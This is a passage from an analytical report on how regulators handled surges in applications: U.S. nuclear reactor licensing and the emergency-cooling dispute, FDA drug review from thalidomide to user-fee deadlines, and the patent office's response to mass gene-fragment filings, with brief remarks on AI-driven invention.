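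The task force reported in October 1967 that existing emergency cooling was good enough to rely on, but admitted that the containment might fail if the cooling did. The AEC had treated containment as an independent last line of defence. Now public safety depended mainly on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

The problem was closer to a mismatch between the rules and the reactors than to a simple backlog, because the AEC had developed its approach for smaller reactors. More reviewers could have read the applications faster, but they would still have needed an experiment to find out whether the cooling would work.

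The AEC had planned the right experiment, which was to deliberately cause a loss of coolant in a test reactor in Idaho. In early 1964 it expected to finish the reactor by July 1966. But the project suffered from weak management and design changes, and the AEC moved some of the project's money to breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. The test reactor was still under construction in 1969.

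### The emergency-cooling dispute

The first warning came from a much smaller experiment in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers in Idaho used electricity to heat a mock reactor core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break, and then pumped in emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant's path, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The result didn't prove that full-sized systems would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and the test equipment differed from a real reactor in other ways too. But it did cast doubt on the calculations experts used to predict such accidents. By the end of 1970, the AEC had already issued construction permits for 43 of the reactors in Cohen's sample. The evidence of a possible hazard arrived after companies had committed themselves to the technology, which is the dilemma Collingridge described.

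The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. It withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, called the rules vague and meaningless. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts.

The AEC then held one set of hearings for all plants to avoid having the same argument over each one. The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. Combining the hearings was a sensible way to save review capacity, but it also made public how much the AEC's own experts disagreed.

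In 1979 an accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, tested a full-sized emergency cooling system. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, the kind of accident the experts had been right to take seriously. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle, so about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity got out.

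### The Calvert Cliffs ruling and the end of the AEC

Meanwhile, Congress had given the AEC more to review. From January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment at hearings only if someone raised it, and not until March 1971.

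Overload was one reason the Atomic Energy Commission in effect chose thinner environmental reviews. Walker and Wellock describe its staff as "all but overwhelmed" by reactor applications, and the agency feared that full reviews would make licensing much slower.

Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The ruling required the AEC to assess each plant's environmental effects itself, and the agency decided not to appeal.

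*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that construction permits issued before the ruling took the AEC an average of 14 months, while applications under review on the day of the ruling took 40 months and later ones took 33. Review times were already rising in the late 1960s, so the ruling explains only part of the increase. But the AEC's shortcut probably added more time than it saved, because the agency had to change its procedures with dozens of cases already under way.

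The AEC had let some companies start building before it finished the environmental review, but it stopped after another court case. As a partial substitute, it separated the environmental and safety reviews and let companies that had passed the environmental one prepare the site and build parts of the plant that didn't involve the reactor.

By then the AEC's two roles, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, had become hard to defend. Its officials had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate in five or ten years. Seaborg left in 1971, and his successor, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles. Critics wanted a regulator that did not also promote nuclear power. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

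In 1974 Congress divided the AEC into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The split removed much of the conflict of interest, but the new commission inherited the unresolved safety questions.

### Who caused the delays

Power companies blamed the regulators. One executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Others, including members of Congress, blamed the environmental groups, states and local residents who opposed permits at the hearings.

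Cohen tested the second explanation by recording which objections opponents raised in each case and how the licensing board dealt with them. Opponents seldom won, and only 4% of the issues raised by the best-organised groups led to a major concession. Only two of those concessions changed a plant's design, both by requiring cooling towers. Arguments over procedure had no measurable effect on how long a case took.

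Some objections did coincide with long delays. Cohen estimated that an unopposed application from 1966 took about 18 months, that objections about severe accidents, including emergency cooling, added another 18 months, and that objections about quality control, evacuation or security added 12. Yet in every severe-accident case, the board ruled that it had no power to decide the issue. Cohen concluded that the delays arose because the AEC could not settle how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable.

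That explanation fits the history of the cooling dispute, but the figures are less certain than they look. Opponents may have fought hardest against plants whose reviews would have been slow anyway. According to Benson, the delay for accident objections was 11 months in the version Cohen published in a law journal.

Licensing was also just one part of getting a reactor running. In 1967 a company needed about seven years to plan, build and start a reactor, so an extra six months for the permit lengthened the project by about 7%. Cohen estimated that the longest licensing delays raised a plant's cost by up to 10%.

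Many later delays arose because power companies postponed or suspended construction. Benson lists trouble raising money and lower forecasts of electricity demand among the main reasons. The two Watts Bar reactors in Tennessee waited exceptionally long for their operating licences because construction had stopped after the applications went in, and regulators could not have licensed unfinished reactors even if they had worked faster.

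### Whether longer reviews made reactors safer

Benson also asked whether the extra time had made the plants safer. The study covers 115 American reactors from 1984 to 2020 and counts the event reports that operators sent to the NRC for each reactor, month by month. Operators have to report events such as an unplanned shutdown, the failure of a safety system or a release of radioactivity above the legal limit. The study starts in 1984 because the NRC introduced the same reporting rules for every plant that year.

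Benson compared reactors in the same year and month, adjusting for their age and size, their builders' experience, their ownership and the politics of their states. A 1% longer review for the operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports. At that rate, a review twice as long would go with about 24% fewer reports (2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76).

Actual reviews lengthened by more than that, from an average of 21 months for licences issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling to 82 months for applications made after it. This 3.9-fold increase corresponds to 42% fewer reports. When Benson varied the method, the 0.4 estimate ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, but longer reviews were still linked to fewer reports.

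As Benson says, the study does not show that longer reviews caused the improvement. The main difficulty is that *T* measures the time between application and licence rather than how closely anyone examined the plant. Cohen explains that regulators timed operating-licence cases to end when construction did. If a company ran short of money and stopped building for two years, its review would therefore look two years longer. The plant might then be safer because its engineers had used the delay to learn from reactors already running.

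Benson partly checked for this by also allowing for construction time and cost, and the estimate stayed at 0.4. This makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out, because construction and the operating-licence review overlapped so much. The comparison could instead understate the benefit of review if badly built plants received more scrutiny and still had more problems later.

The safety gain is also modest in practice. Few of the reported events were serious, so the study provides little evidence about the risk of a meltdown. And a typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, long after most of these plants were licensed. Changes in how companies ran their reactors probably affected the number of these minor events much more than differences in the original review did.

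Longer reviews for construction permits had no measurable link with safety, possibly because the designs were still unfinished at that stage. Another possible reason is that the biggest improvements, such as the emergency-cooling rules, applied to every reactor, so they would not show up in a comparison between reactors. Benson also suspects that much of the variation in permit times came from the Calvert Cliffs ruling and from congestion at the AEC. If an application sits unread for six months, approval takes longer even though nobody has examined the reactor more closely.

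## Drug review in the United States from thalidomide to the user-fee deadlines

In 1962, Congress began to require proof that medicines work, which gave the FDA more to examine in every application, much as the environmental law of 1970 later did for nuclear regulators. The requirement covered thousands of drugs that the agency had approved since 1938 as well as future ones, so the FDA acquired a huge backlog without any surge of invention.

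### What changed in 1962

The 1938 drug law, passed after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. If reviewers fell behind, a drug could therefore reach the market before they had finished reviewing it.

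In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. She refused to approve the drug because the company had little clinical evidence and almost nothing on the effects of long-term use. Merrell put heavy pressure on Kelsey and her superiors. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

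Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is the FDA's most famous success, but some Americans still received the drug. Before 1962, companies could test a drug on people without telling the FDA. Merrell had distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 patients in the United States without its approval, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country.

The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective, from well-controlled trials run by qualified experts. Companies also had to report harmful effects after approval and, with some exceptions, get consent from trial participants. Congress ended approval by default, under which a drug could reach the market because the FDA was slow to review it. The FDA now had 180 days to decide, or longer if the applicant agreed, and a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it.

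### Re-examining 4,000 drugs

About 4,000 of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were still on sale. Congress delayed applying the new standard to them for two years, until October 1964. The FDA then asked companies for evidence, and the industry went to court instead of supplying it.

In 1966 a new commissioner, James Goddard, hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess the drugs. He was delegating the work, but to independent scientists rather than to the companies. According to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013), 180 specialists served on 30 panels, each covering a type of medicine. They used the companies' submissions, answers to further questions, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim for a drug separately, since a pill might relieve pain but do nothing for a fever.

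The drugs had about 16,000 approved uses in total, an average of more than 500 for each six-member panel. Two panels had about 300 heart and circulation medicines to assess, according to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*. The panels sent the FDA their first reports in October 1967 and their last in April 1969.

The panels found that only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed, and 40% of the uses fell short of an "effective" rating. After companies submitted more evidence, the FDA concluded in its final judgments that about a third of the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work.

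Acting on the reports took far longer than writing them. The FDA evaluated each report before publishing it. A company then had 12 months to find better evidence if the drug was "probably effective", six months if it was "possibly effective", and 30 days if the FDA saw no substantial evidence. After that, the company could ask for a hearing and keep selling the drug in the meantime.

A public health group sued over the delay, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the figures in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). The panels had delivered 2,824 reports in 18 months, about 157 a month. The FDA began evaluating them in January 1968 and still had 814 left in February 1972, so it had dealt with about 41 a month. It had sent 327 of the 814 back to the panels for a second look. In 1970, the commissioner had told the court that the agency would publish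 everything by July 1971.

The FDA argued that its published ratings were not formal findings and that it could therefore choose when to start removing a drug. The judge rejected this, pointing out that Congress had already allowed the companies two years. The FDA had also left some drugs on sale when their makers had not asked for a hearing. The judge decided to set the agency a deadline.

The FDA had finished 98% of the review by 1984. The agency's current page on the review, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, lists final decisions as late as April 2022, nearly 60 years after the law, and six cases still open. The drugs in those cases may stay on the market until the FDA decides.

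The outside panels solved the shortage of scientific reviewers, but only the FDA could do the legal work of removing a drug. Companies had good reason to prolong that work, because they could keep selling an old drug during its re-examination, whereas they lose sales while waiting for a decision on a new one. A government that let AI-designed products go on sale before reviewing them would give companies the same reason to stall.

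### The drug lag

By the 1970s, drug companies and some economists were blaming the 1962 law for a "drug lag", meaning that useful medicines reached Americans years after they reached Europeans. GAO tested the complaint by following all 132 applications that companies submitted to the FDA in 1975. The agency approved one within six months and 69 by the end of May 1979. GAO's average approval time of 20 months covers only those 69, so it excludes any drug approved later.

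GAO also compared approval times for 14 drugs that the FDA considered important advances:

| Country | Average approval time |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 28 months |
| United States | 23 months |
| Norway | 17 months |
| Canada | 16 months |
| Switzerland | 12 months |
| United Kingdom | 5 months |

The FDA's parent department objected that GAO had chosen drugs that favoured the foreign agencies and had relied on interviews for its information from abroad. Those are fair criticisms of the averages, but individual cases are harder to dismiss. The maker of prazosin, a drug for high blood pressure, applied in the United States two months before applying in Britain. The British approved the drug in six months and the FDA in 40.

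Much of the delay came from how the FDA and the companies worked together. The agency sent 129 of the 132 applications back for more information, some of them four times. Companies complained that each reviewer wanted something different, and one official described "the target moving faster than the bullet". When a reviewer left or changed jobs, the replacement often started again, which happened in 17 of the 45 cases GAO examined closely. Nearly half the reviewers GAO interviewed waited for their colleagues to finish before telling a company about problems, which could take another four months.

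The FDA also did little to prioritize important drugs. Reviews took 21 months on average for important drugs and 19 for others, although delaying an important drug harms patients much more. The agency had set a goal of cutting review times by 25% for important drugs and 15% for the rest.

GAO's findings show that an agency can be slow without a surge in applications. Extra reviewers might have helped with the uneven workload but would not have made the FDA's instructions clearer. GAO did not ask whether faster review would have let more harmful drugs through.

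### What AIDS activists changed

AIDS made delay much more visible. People with the disease in the 1980s expected to die within a few years, and many knew the names of the experimental drugs they could not get. They organised, and some became expert in how trials worked. In October 1988 the protest group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Its members wanted the agency to approve drugs sooner and let patients take experimental ones once early tests had shown them to be reasonably safe. They also objected to trials that gave some dying patients a placebo.

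The FDA had already begun to give patients faster access to AIDS drugs. In March 1987 it approved AZT, the first drug for AIDS, less than four months after the company applied. New rules that year let companies give promising experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside trials, an arrangement known as expanded access. Under a later version called the parallel track, people with AIDS who could not join a trial could take a second drug, ddI, while the trials continued.

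Under expanded access, the regulator allows patients to bypass review and get a drug before it is approved. This doesn't reduce the number of files awaiting review, and the company still has to finish its trials. Some researchers feared that patients would stop volunteering for trials if they could get the drug anyway. That would be a more serious problem in a surge of new drugs, when many companies would need volunteers at once.

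### Approval on early signs

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions with no good alternative. A company could win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For an HIV drug, this might be a rise in the immune cells that the virus destroys, and for a cancer drug it is often a shrinking tumour. Researchers can see either result long before they know whether patients live longer.

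In exchange, the company had to run a further trial after approval to confirm that the drug helped. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, an economic evaluation, notes that the first trials were often small and lacked a comparison group. It adds that companies had not completed confirmatory trials for nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020.

Most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* counted 87 approved uses still on the market. For 19 of them, or 22%, a confirmatory trial had found that patients lived longer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reported the same finding in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials, or 33%. The second share is probably higher because that study concentrated on drugs that had won full approval, which leaves out those with unfinished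 trials.

Longer survival is hard to demonstrate because a trial may end too early to detect it, or patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. Results on other measures were better but mixed. Only 35 of the 102 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found a significant difference. On a European scale that combines several kinds of benefit, 47% of the trials that researchers could score showed a high benefit, 30% an intermediate one and 23% a low one.

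Drugs that extended life also moved to full approval faster, in a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the others. Patients therefore spent longer taking provisionally approved drugs when the eventual evidence was weaker. This is partly to be expected, because a large benefit shows up sooner in a trial.

The FDA was slow to enforce its requirement for follow-up studies of drugs approved on surrogate measures. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2009) examined the agency's oversight of these drugs. According to PharmTech's summary of the findings, *GAO Report Calls Out FDA's Poor Oversight of Accelerated Drug Approvals*, the FDA had never removed a drug because a required study was missing or had failed. One company had still not finished its study after 13 years.

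The FDA has since become stricter. In 2011 it revoked its approval of Avastin for breast cancer after disappointing results in later trials, and in 2022 Congress let it require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. But companies have much the same incentives as in the 1960s, because they earn money from a drug while they look for proof that it works.

Accelerated approval shortens trials much more than it shortens the FDA's review. If AI produced many more promising drugs, companies could use this route to submit them years earlier, with less evidence. The FDA would then have more applications to decide and more unfinished trials to press companies to complete.

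### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The 180-day limit of 1962 had little effect because the FDA lost nothing by missing it. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide most applications on time.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) describe how the deadlines work in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. The review period starts when the application arrives. The FDA had 12 months for a standard drug, cut to ten after Congress renewed the law in 1997, and six for a "priority" drug that offers a major improvement. It has to meet the target for nine in ten applications or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff. Once a deadline has passed, though, reviewers have much less reason to hurry that drug.

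The separate deadline for priority drugs gave the FDA the triage that GAO had found missing. The user fees also paid for more staff. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although some of that growth may have come before the fees.

Reviews became much faster. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the user-fee law and found that most of the law's effect came in the first five years. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives longer times, 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, but the proportional drop is almost the same.

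This is the best evidence so far that a regulator can raise its review capacity quickly. Fees also help in a surge because each extra application brings in some money, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had to ask the president for reviewers and mostly didn't get them. But an agency can collect fees faster than it can hire and train reviewers, and in the 1990s the FDA was dealing with a slow process rather than a sudden doubling of applications.

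It was harder to tell whether patients were better off, and GAO's *FDA User Fees* warned that the available measures could not show this. GAO wanted Congress to require the government to report how many applications the FDA refused, rejected or sent back each year, as well as how many it approved. Congress did not include this requirement in the 1997 renewal.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

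Deadlines can also make reviews less thorough if staff hurry to finish. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the version they first published, the odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. These estimates were imprecise, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

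FDA officials challenged the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter and his co-authors issued a correction. The dispute mattered because companies withdraw so few drugs for safety reasons that moving a handful from one group to the other could change the result.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question with a longer record, first examining when the FDA made its decisions on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in each month of its review if it had not already done so. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell to about a twelfth of its peak by the eighth month. Before the user-fee law, approvals had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month.

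Standard drugs provided an even better test because their deadline changed. Approvals bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, then in the tenth after it became ten. It is hard to see what else could have moved the peak.

The researchers then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For those approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. For example, if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 12% of those approved just before a deadline would be. The FDA and manufacturers also issued more safety alerts about the drugs approved just before a deadline.

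Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the difference might arise because deadlines cut short the last discussions about labels and how to manage a drug's risks. But reviewers may also have taken the full time over drugs that already worried them, and those drugs might have caused more harm however long the review lasted. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, some of which were presumably difficult too, so the reviewers' existing worries may not explain the whole difference.

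In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli of the FDA replied that the 2012 analysis left out obvious explanations and that its data contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added other factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending their agency's record. Because withdrawals are so rare, a non-significant result does not rule out a real effect.

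It seems clear that deadlines bunch approvals, and plausible but unsettled that this makes drugs less safe. Some support comes from research that Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li summarised for the Cato Institute. They studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.6% of drugs received approval in December, more than twice the average for other months. As far as the researchers knew, none of these agencies had a formal target for the calendar year, but staff apparently wanted to finish pending work before it ended.

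Drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths, even when the researchers compared drugs for the same disease. The December rush was largest in years when the agency had approved relatively few drugs in the earlier months, and drugs approved in those Decembers were associated with still more harm. One might fear something similar in a surge of invention, with reviewers hurrying most when they have the most work left. The researchers estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate is rough, and they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs earlier.

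### Whether faster review was worth it

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, compared the benefits of the user-fee law with its harms. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" for the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons was about 56,000 years of life. On these figures, the law did at least three times as much good as harm.

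Philipson and colleagues calculated the first number by valuing the gains in money, including drug companies' extra profits, and converting the total into years of life, rather than by counting patients whom earlier approval had saved.

The estimate of harm may also be too low. It relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and many harmful reactions go unreported. The largest case was Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. FDA safety scientist David Graham and several colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If a tenth of the people in the lower figure died, and each lost ten years of life, Vioxx alone took 88,000 years of life. If a quarter died, it took 220,000, more than the low estimate of the law's entire benefit.

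Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figure as coming from a model built on assumptions. It is also unclear how much of the harm was due to the user-fee law. Under the old system, the FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway, several months later, and most of the same patients would have taken it.

The law probably helped the average patient by removing months of waiting that had served little purpose. But the average effect depends heavily on rare mistakes with very popular drugs. An agency that approved twice as many drugs a year would have about twice as many chances to make such a mistake, even if it reviewed each drug as carefully as before. The damage would depend on how soon somebody noticed the mistake. Vioxx, for example, stayed on sale for five years.

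## Automated gene sequencing and the patent office in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had to deal with discoveries made largely by machines, whereas people had done most of the inventing behind the reactor and drug backlogs. Automated sequencers could read pieces of genes much faster than biologists could work out what the genes did, and the sequencers' owners applied for patents on the pieces.

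### Fragments of unknown genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long molecule whose four chemical units work like letters. When a cell uses a gene, it makes a temporary copy of it and uses that copy to build a protein. Researchers can collect these copies from a piece of tissue, turn them back into DNA and have a machine read a few hundred letters from one end of each. Each of these gene fragments, called an "expressed sequence tag", shows that a gene was active in that tissue, but not what the gene does.

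Craig Venter's laboratory at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, used automated sequencing to read gene fragments from brain tissue. NIH first applied for patents in June 1991, on 337 genes. In February 1992 it filed for about 2,400 fragments, which came from roughly 5% of all human genes, according to the newsletter BioWorld. The application claimed every human protein-coding gene that contained one of the fragments, but no method of using them. Such a patent could have given NIH rights over a gene that another laboratory later spent years studying.

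Venter told BioWorld that anyone could now buy the technology and repeat in three months what had taken NIH five years. That is a 20-fold speed-up, though only for one narrow task.

By October 1992 the patent office had rejected the NIH application, according to The Scientist's *HHS Secretary Sullivan To Determine If NIH Gene Patent Quest Is Over*. Companies still filed, and by mid-1996 they had applied for patents on hundreds of thousands of sequences, according to Human Genome News' *Industry Moves DNA Patenting Forward* (1996).

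### The load on examiners

A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and whether the applicant has explained it well enough for others to use. To find out whether a gene fragment was new, the patent office had to compare it with databases of known sequences. USPTO's *Notice of Hearings and Request for Comments* (1995) estimated that every 100 sequences needed 15 hours of computer time, costing $1,500, and 65 hours of examiner time to evaluate the results.

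Seachrist (1997) reported that the office had 350 applications covering 500,000 sequences. The table applies the office's rates to them.

| | 100 sequences | Average application (about 1,430 sequences) | All 350 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer time | 15 hours | 214 hours | 75,000 hours |
| Cost of computer time | $1,500 | $21,400 | $7.5 million |
| Examiner time | 65 hours | 929 hours | 325,000 hours |

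The USPTO warned in its *Notice of Meeting To Provide Information to the Public* (1996) that a small number of applications would take up a large share of its sequence-search staff and biotechnology examiners for over a year. The average application would have taken one examiner about six months, and all 350 would have taken about 160 examiners a full year. The office expected to spend $9 million on them, which looks low, since the computer time alone would have cost $7.5 million.

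An office that counted only applications would have missed this surge, because 350 is a tiny number for an agency that receives hundreds of thousands a year. Fees for the 350 applications came to about $350,000, or 4% of the estimated cost, because the fee was about $1,000 however many sequences an application contained. User fees pay for extra reviewers in a surge only if they rise with the amount of work.

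### Ten sequences at a time

In October 1996 the office announced that it would normally examine no more than ten unrelated sequences in one application. This was partly a concession, because the office could have insisted on one. USPTO's *Examination of Patent Applications Containing Nucleotide Sequences* explains that the law already let the office restrict an application to a single invention, and that the office regarded sequences that code for different proteins as separate inventions.

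A company with 10,000 sequences now needed 1,000 applications. William Haseltine, who ran the sequencing company Human Genome Sciences, told Seachrist that having that many examined might cost his company $1 million, or $100 a sequence, where the average had been 70 cents. He still welcomed the change, because the office would now examine the applications instead of letting them sit unexamined.

Charles Lipsey, a patent lawyer, expected companies to pick out their most promising sequences. They could judge better than an examiner which sequences might make money, although they often had to guess because they didn't know what the genes did.

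The office withdrew the ten-sequence allowance in 2007 and returned to its ordinary rules on separate inventions. GenBank, a public database of sequences, had grown from about 1 million entries in 1996 to 55 million in 2006, according to USPTO's *Examination of Patent Applications Containing Nucleotide Sequences* (2007), so each search took longer and turned up more earlier work to compare. Claims had also become more complicated. Sequencing machines had given examiners both more sequences to examine and more known sequences to check each one against. AI could do the same in other fields if it produces both patent applications and the papers that examiners have to search.

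### Requiring a real use

The ten-sequence limit left open whether a fragment of an unknown gene deserved a patent. For a time the office seemed to think such fragments did. John Doll, who ran its biotechnology examining group, told BioCentury that the office might approve the first of these patents in two to three months (BioCentury's *PTO to pull trigger on gene fragments*).

In January 2001 the office issued guidelines that required an invention to have a specific, substantial and credible use. A specific use is particular to the invention, not shared by a whole class of things. A substantial use is a real-world use, not further research to find out what the invention is good for. A credible use is one that an expert in the field would believe.

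The test case was an application by Dane Fisher and Raghunath Lalgudi for five fragments of maize genes, out of more than 32,000 they had disclosed. They listed seven uses, including mapping the maize genome and measuring gene activity. An examiner rejected the claim, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed in *In Re Dane K. Fisher and Raghunath v. Lalgudi* (2005). Any fragment of any maize gene could have served the same seven purposes, and the applicants had no evidence that anyone had used these five for any of them.

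Fisher and Lalgudi compared their fragments to a microscope, which is also a research tool. The judges replied that a microscope immediately shows the structure of whatever is under it, while a fragment can only detect genetic material that matches it. They relied on a 1966 Supreme Court ruling that "a patent is not a hunting license". In their view, the office had applied an old rule to a new kind of discovery, so the standard was higher than the one Doll had seemed ready to apply, but no higher than the old rule required.

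One of the three judges, Randall Rader, dissented, arguing that the fragments did help scientists isolate and study other molecules, and that the office routinely granted patents on laboratory tools. Jameson (2006) also thought that the majority had misread the 1966 case and paid too little attention to policy.

The majority had refused to consider some of the policy arguments, holding that the trouble an "onslaught" of applications might cause the office had no bearing on whether an invention was useful, and that such concerns were for Congress. An agency therefore can't expect the courts to uphold a stricter standard unless it has a good reason other than its workload.

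### Why a standard can do what hiring cannot

An office that has fallen behind can hire more examiners, but applicants whose machines do most of the work can buy more machines and file twice as many applications. To keep up, the office would have to expand as fast as the machines improved.

If applicants must show a real use for a gene, they have to work out what it does before filing. Suppose a company can read 1,000 gene fragments a year but can work out what the genes do for only ten of them. Under the stricter standard it has ten good applications a year, and faster sequencers won't give it any more. Companies can still file bad applications, but they have less reason to pay for them.

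The bad applications also take less time to reject. An examiner can reject an invention for having no real use without searching earlier patents and papers, which was the expensive part of examining gene fragments. Once the court had decided that Fisher's seven uses were too general, examiners could use the same reason to reject any other application that listed them.

The figures fit this account but don't prove it. According to the National Research Council's *Reaping the Benefits of Genomic and Proteomic Research* (2006), the number of patents issued in the field began to accelerate in 1991, peaked at 4,500 in 2001, fell sharply in 2002 and continued to fall through 2004. These are patents granted, not applications filed, and the pattern may also have other causes. For example, scientists were publishing whole genomes, so fewer sequences were new.

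The approach also depends on the slow work of finding out what each gene does, which machines can't yet do reliably. If AI could do it, companies could state a specific and believable use for every sequence almost as fast as they read it. The patent office might then have to ask for laboratory results, and producing those would become the slow step.

### What examiners do with less time

The patent office also provides some of the best evidence on less thorough review. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, relied on the fact that the office gives examiners less time for each application as it promotes them. Each promotion cuts that time by about 10 to 15%. Examiners of AI inventions had 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 hours at the highest.

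Frakes and Wasserman studied about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results don't simply reflect differences between strict and lenient examiners. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were probably not getting better inventions.

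Examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. By the top grade, when they had roughly half as much time for each application, their grant rate had risen by 19 percentage points. The rise was 11 points when Frakes and Wasserman also controlled for years of experience, and 9 when they followed only examiners who had risen through all the grades. The office granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that this rate would be about 14 points lower if every examiner had as much time as the most junior group.

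Other explanations are possible. Examiners might become more lenient with age, but grant rates jumped at promotion and then tended to drift down while an examiner stayed at the same grade. Supervisors also check senior examiners less, which may account for some of the rise at the last two promotions, when examiners gain the right to sign off on their own decisions. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that gave them no such right, though supervisors could have informally relaxed their checks then too.

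As examiners had less time, obviousness made up a smaller share of their rejections. Showing that an invention is obvious takes the most time, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions. Rejections for lack of usefulness or for an unpatentable subject did not fall. This supports the idea that a usefulness test can hold up better in a surge than a test that requires a long search.

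Frakes and Wasserman assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and inferred that many of the extra patents were invalid. Patent owners were also less likely to pay to renew patents granted by promoted examiners, which suggests that these patents were worth less.

The effect would probably differ in size at other agencies. The patent office has to grant a patent unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse, so a hurried examiner tends to grant it. But a drug company has to prove its case to the FDA, where a hurried reviewer could just as easily send the application back.

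### The patent office in 2025 and 2026

The patent office's backlog of unexamined applications reached a record of almost 838,000 in January 2025. Squires (2026), the office's director, told Congress that the backlog had fallen to 788,229 by the end of September 2025 and set a target of about 688,000 for the end of September 2026. In April 2026 the office announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it was issuing more first decisions than it was receiving new applications (USPTO, 2026). By August the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, still well above the target.

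Some of the waiting has moved to a later stage. *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11% since January 2025. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests for the office to continue examining an application have also risen sharply, partly because the office has been issuing first decisions faster.

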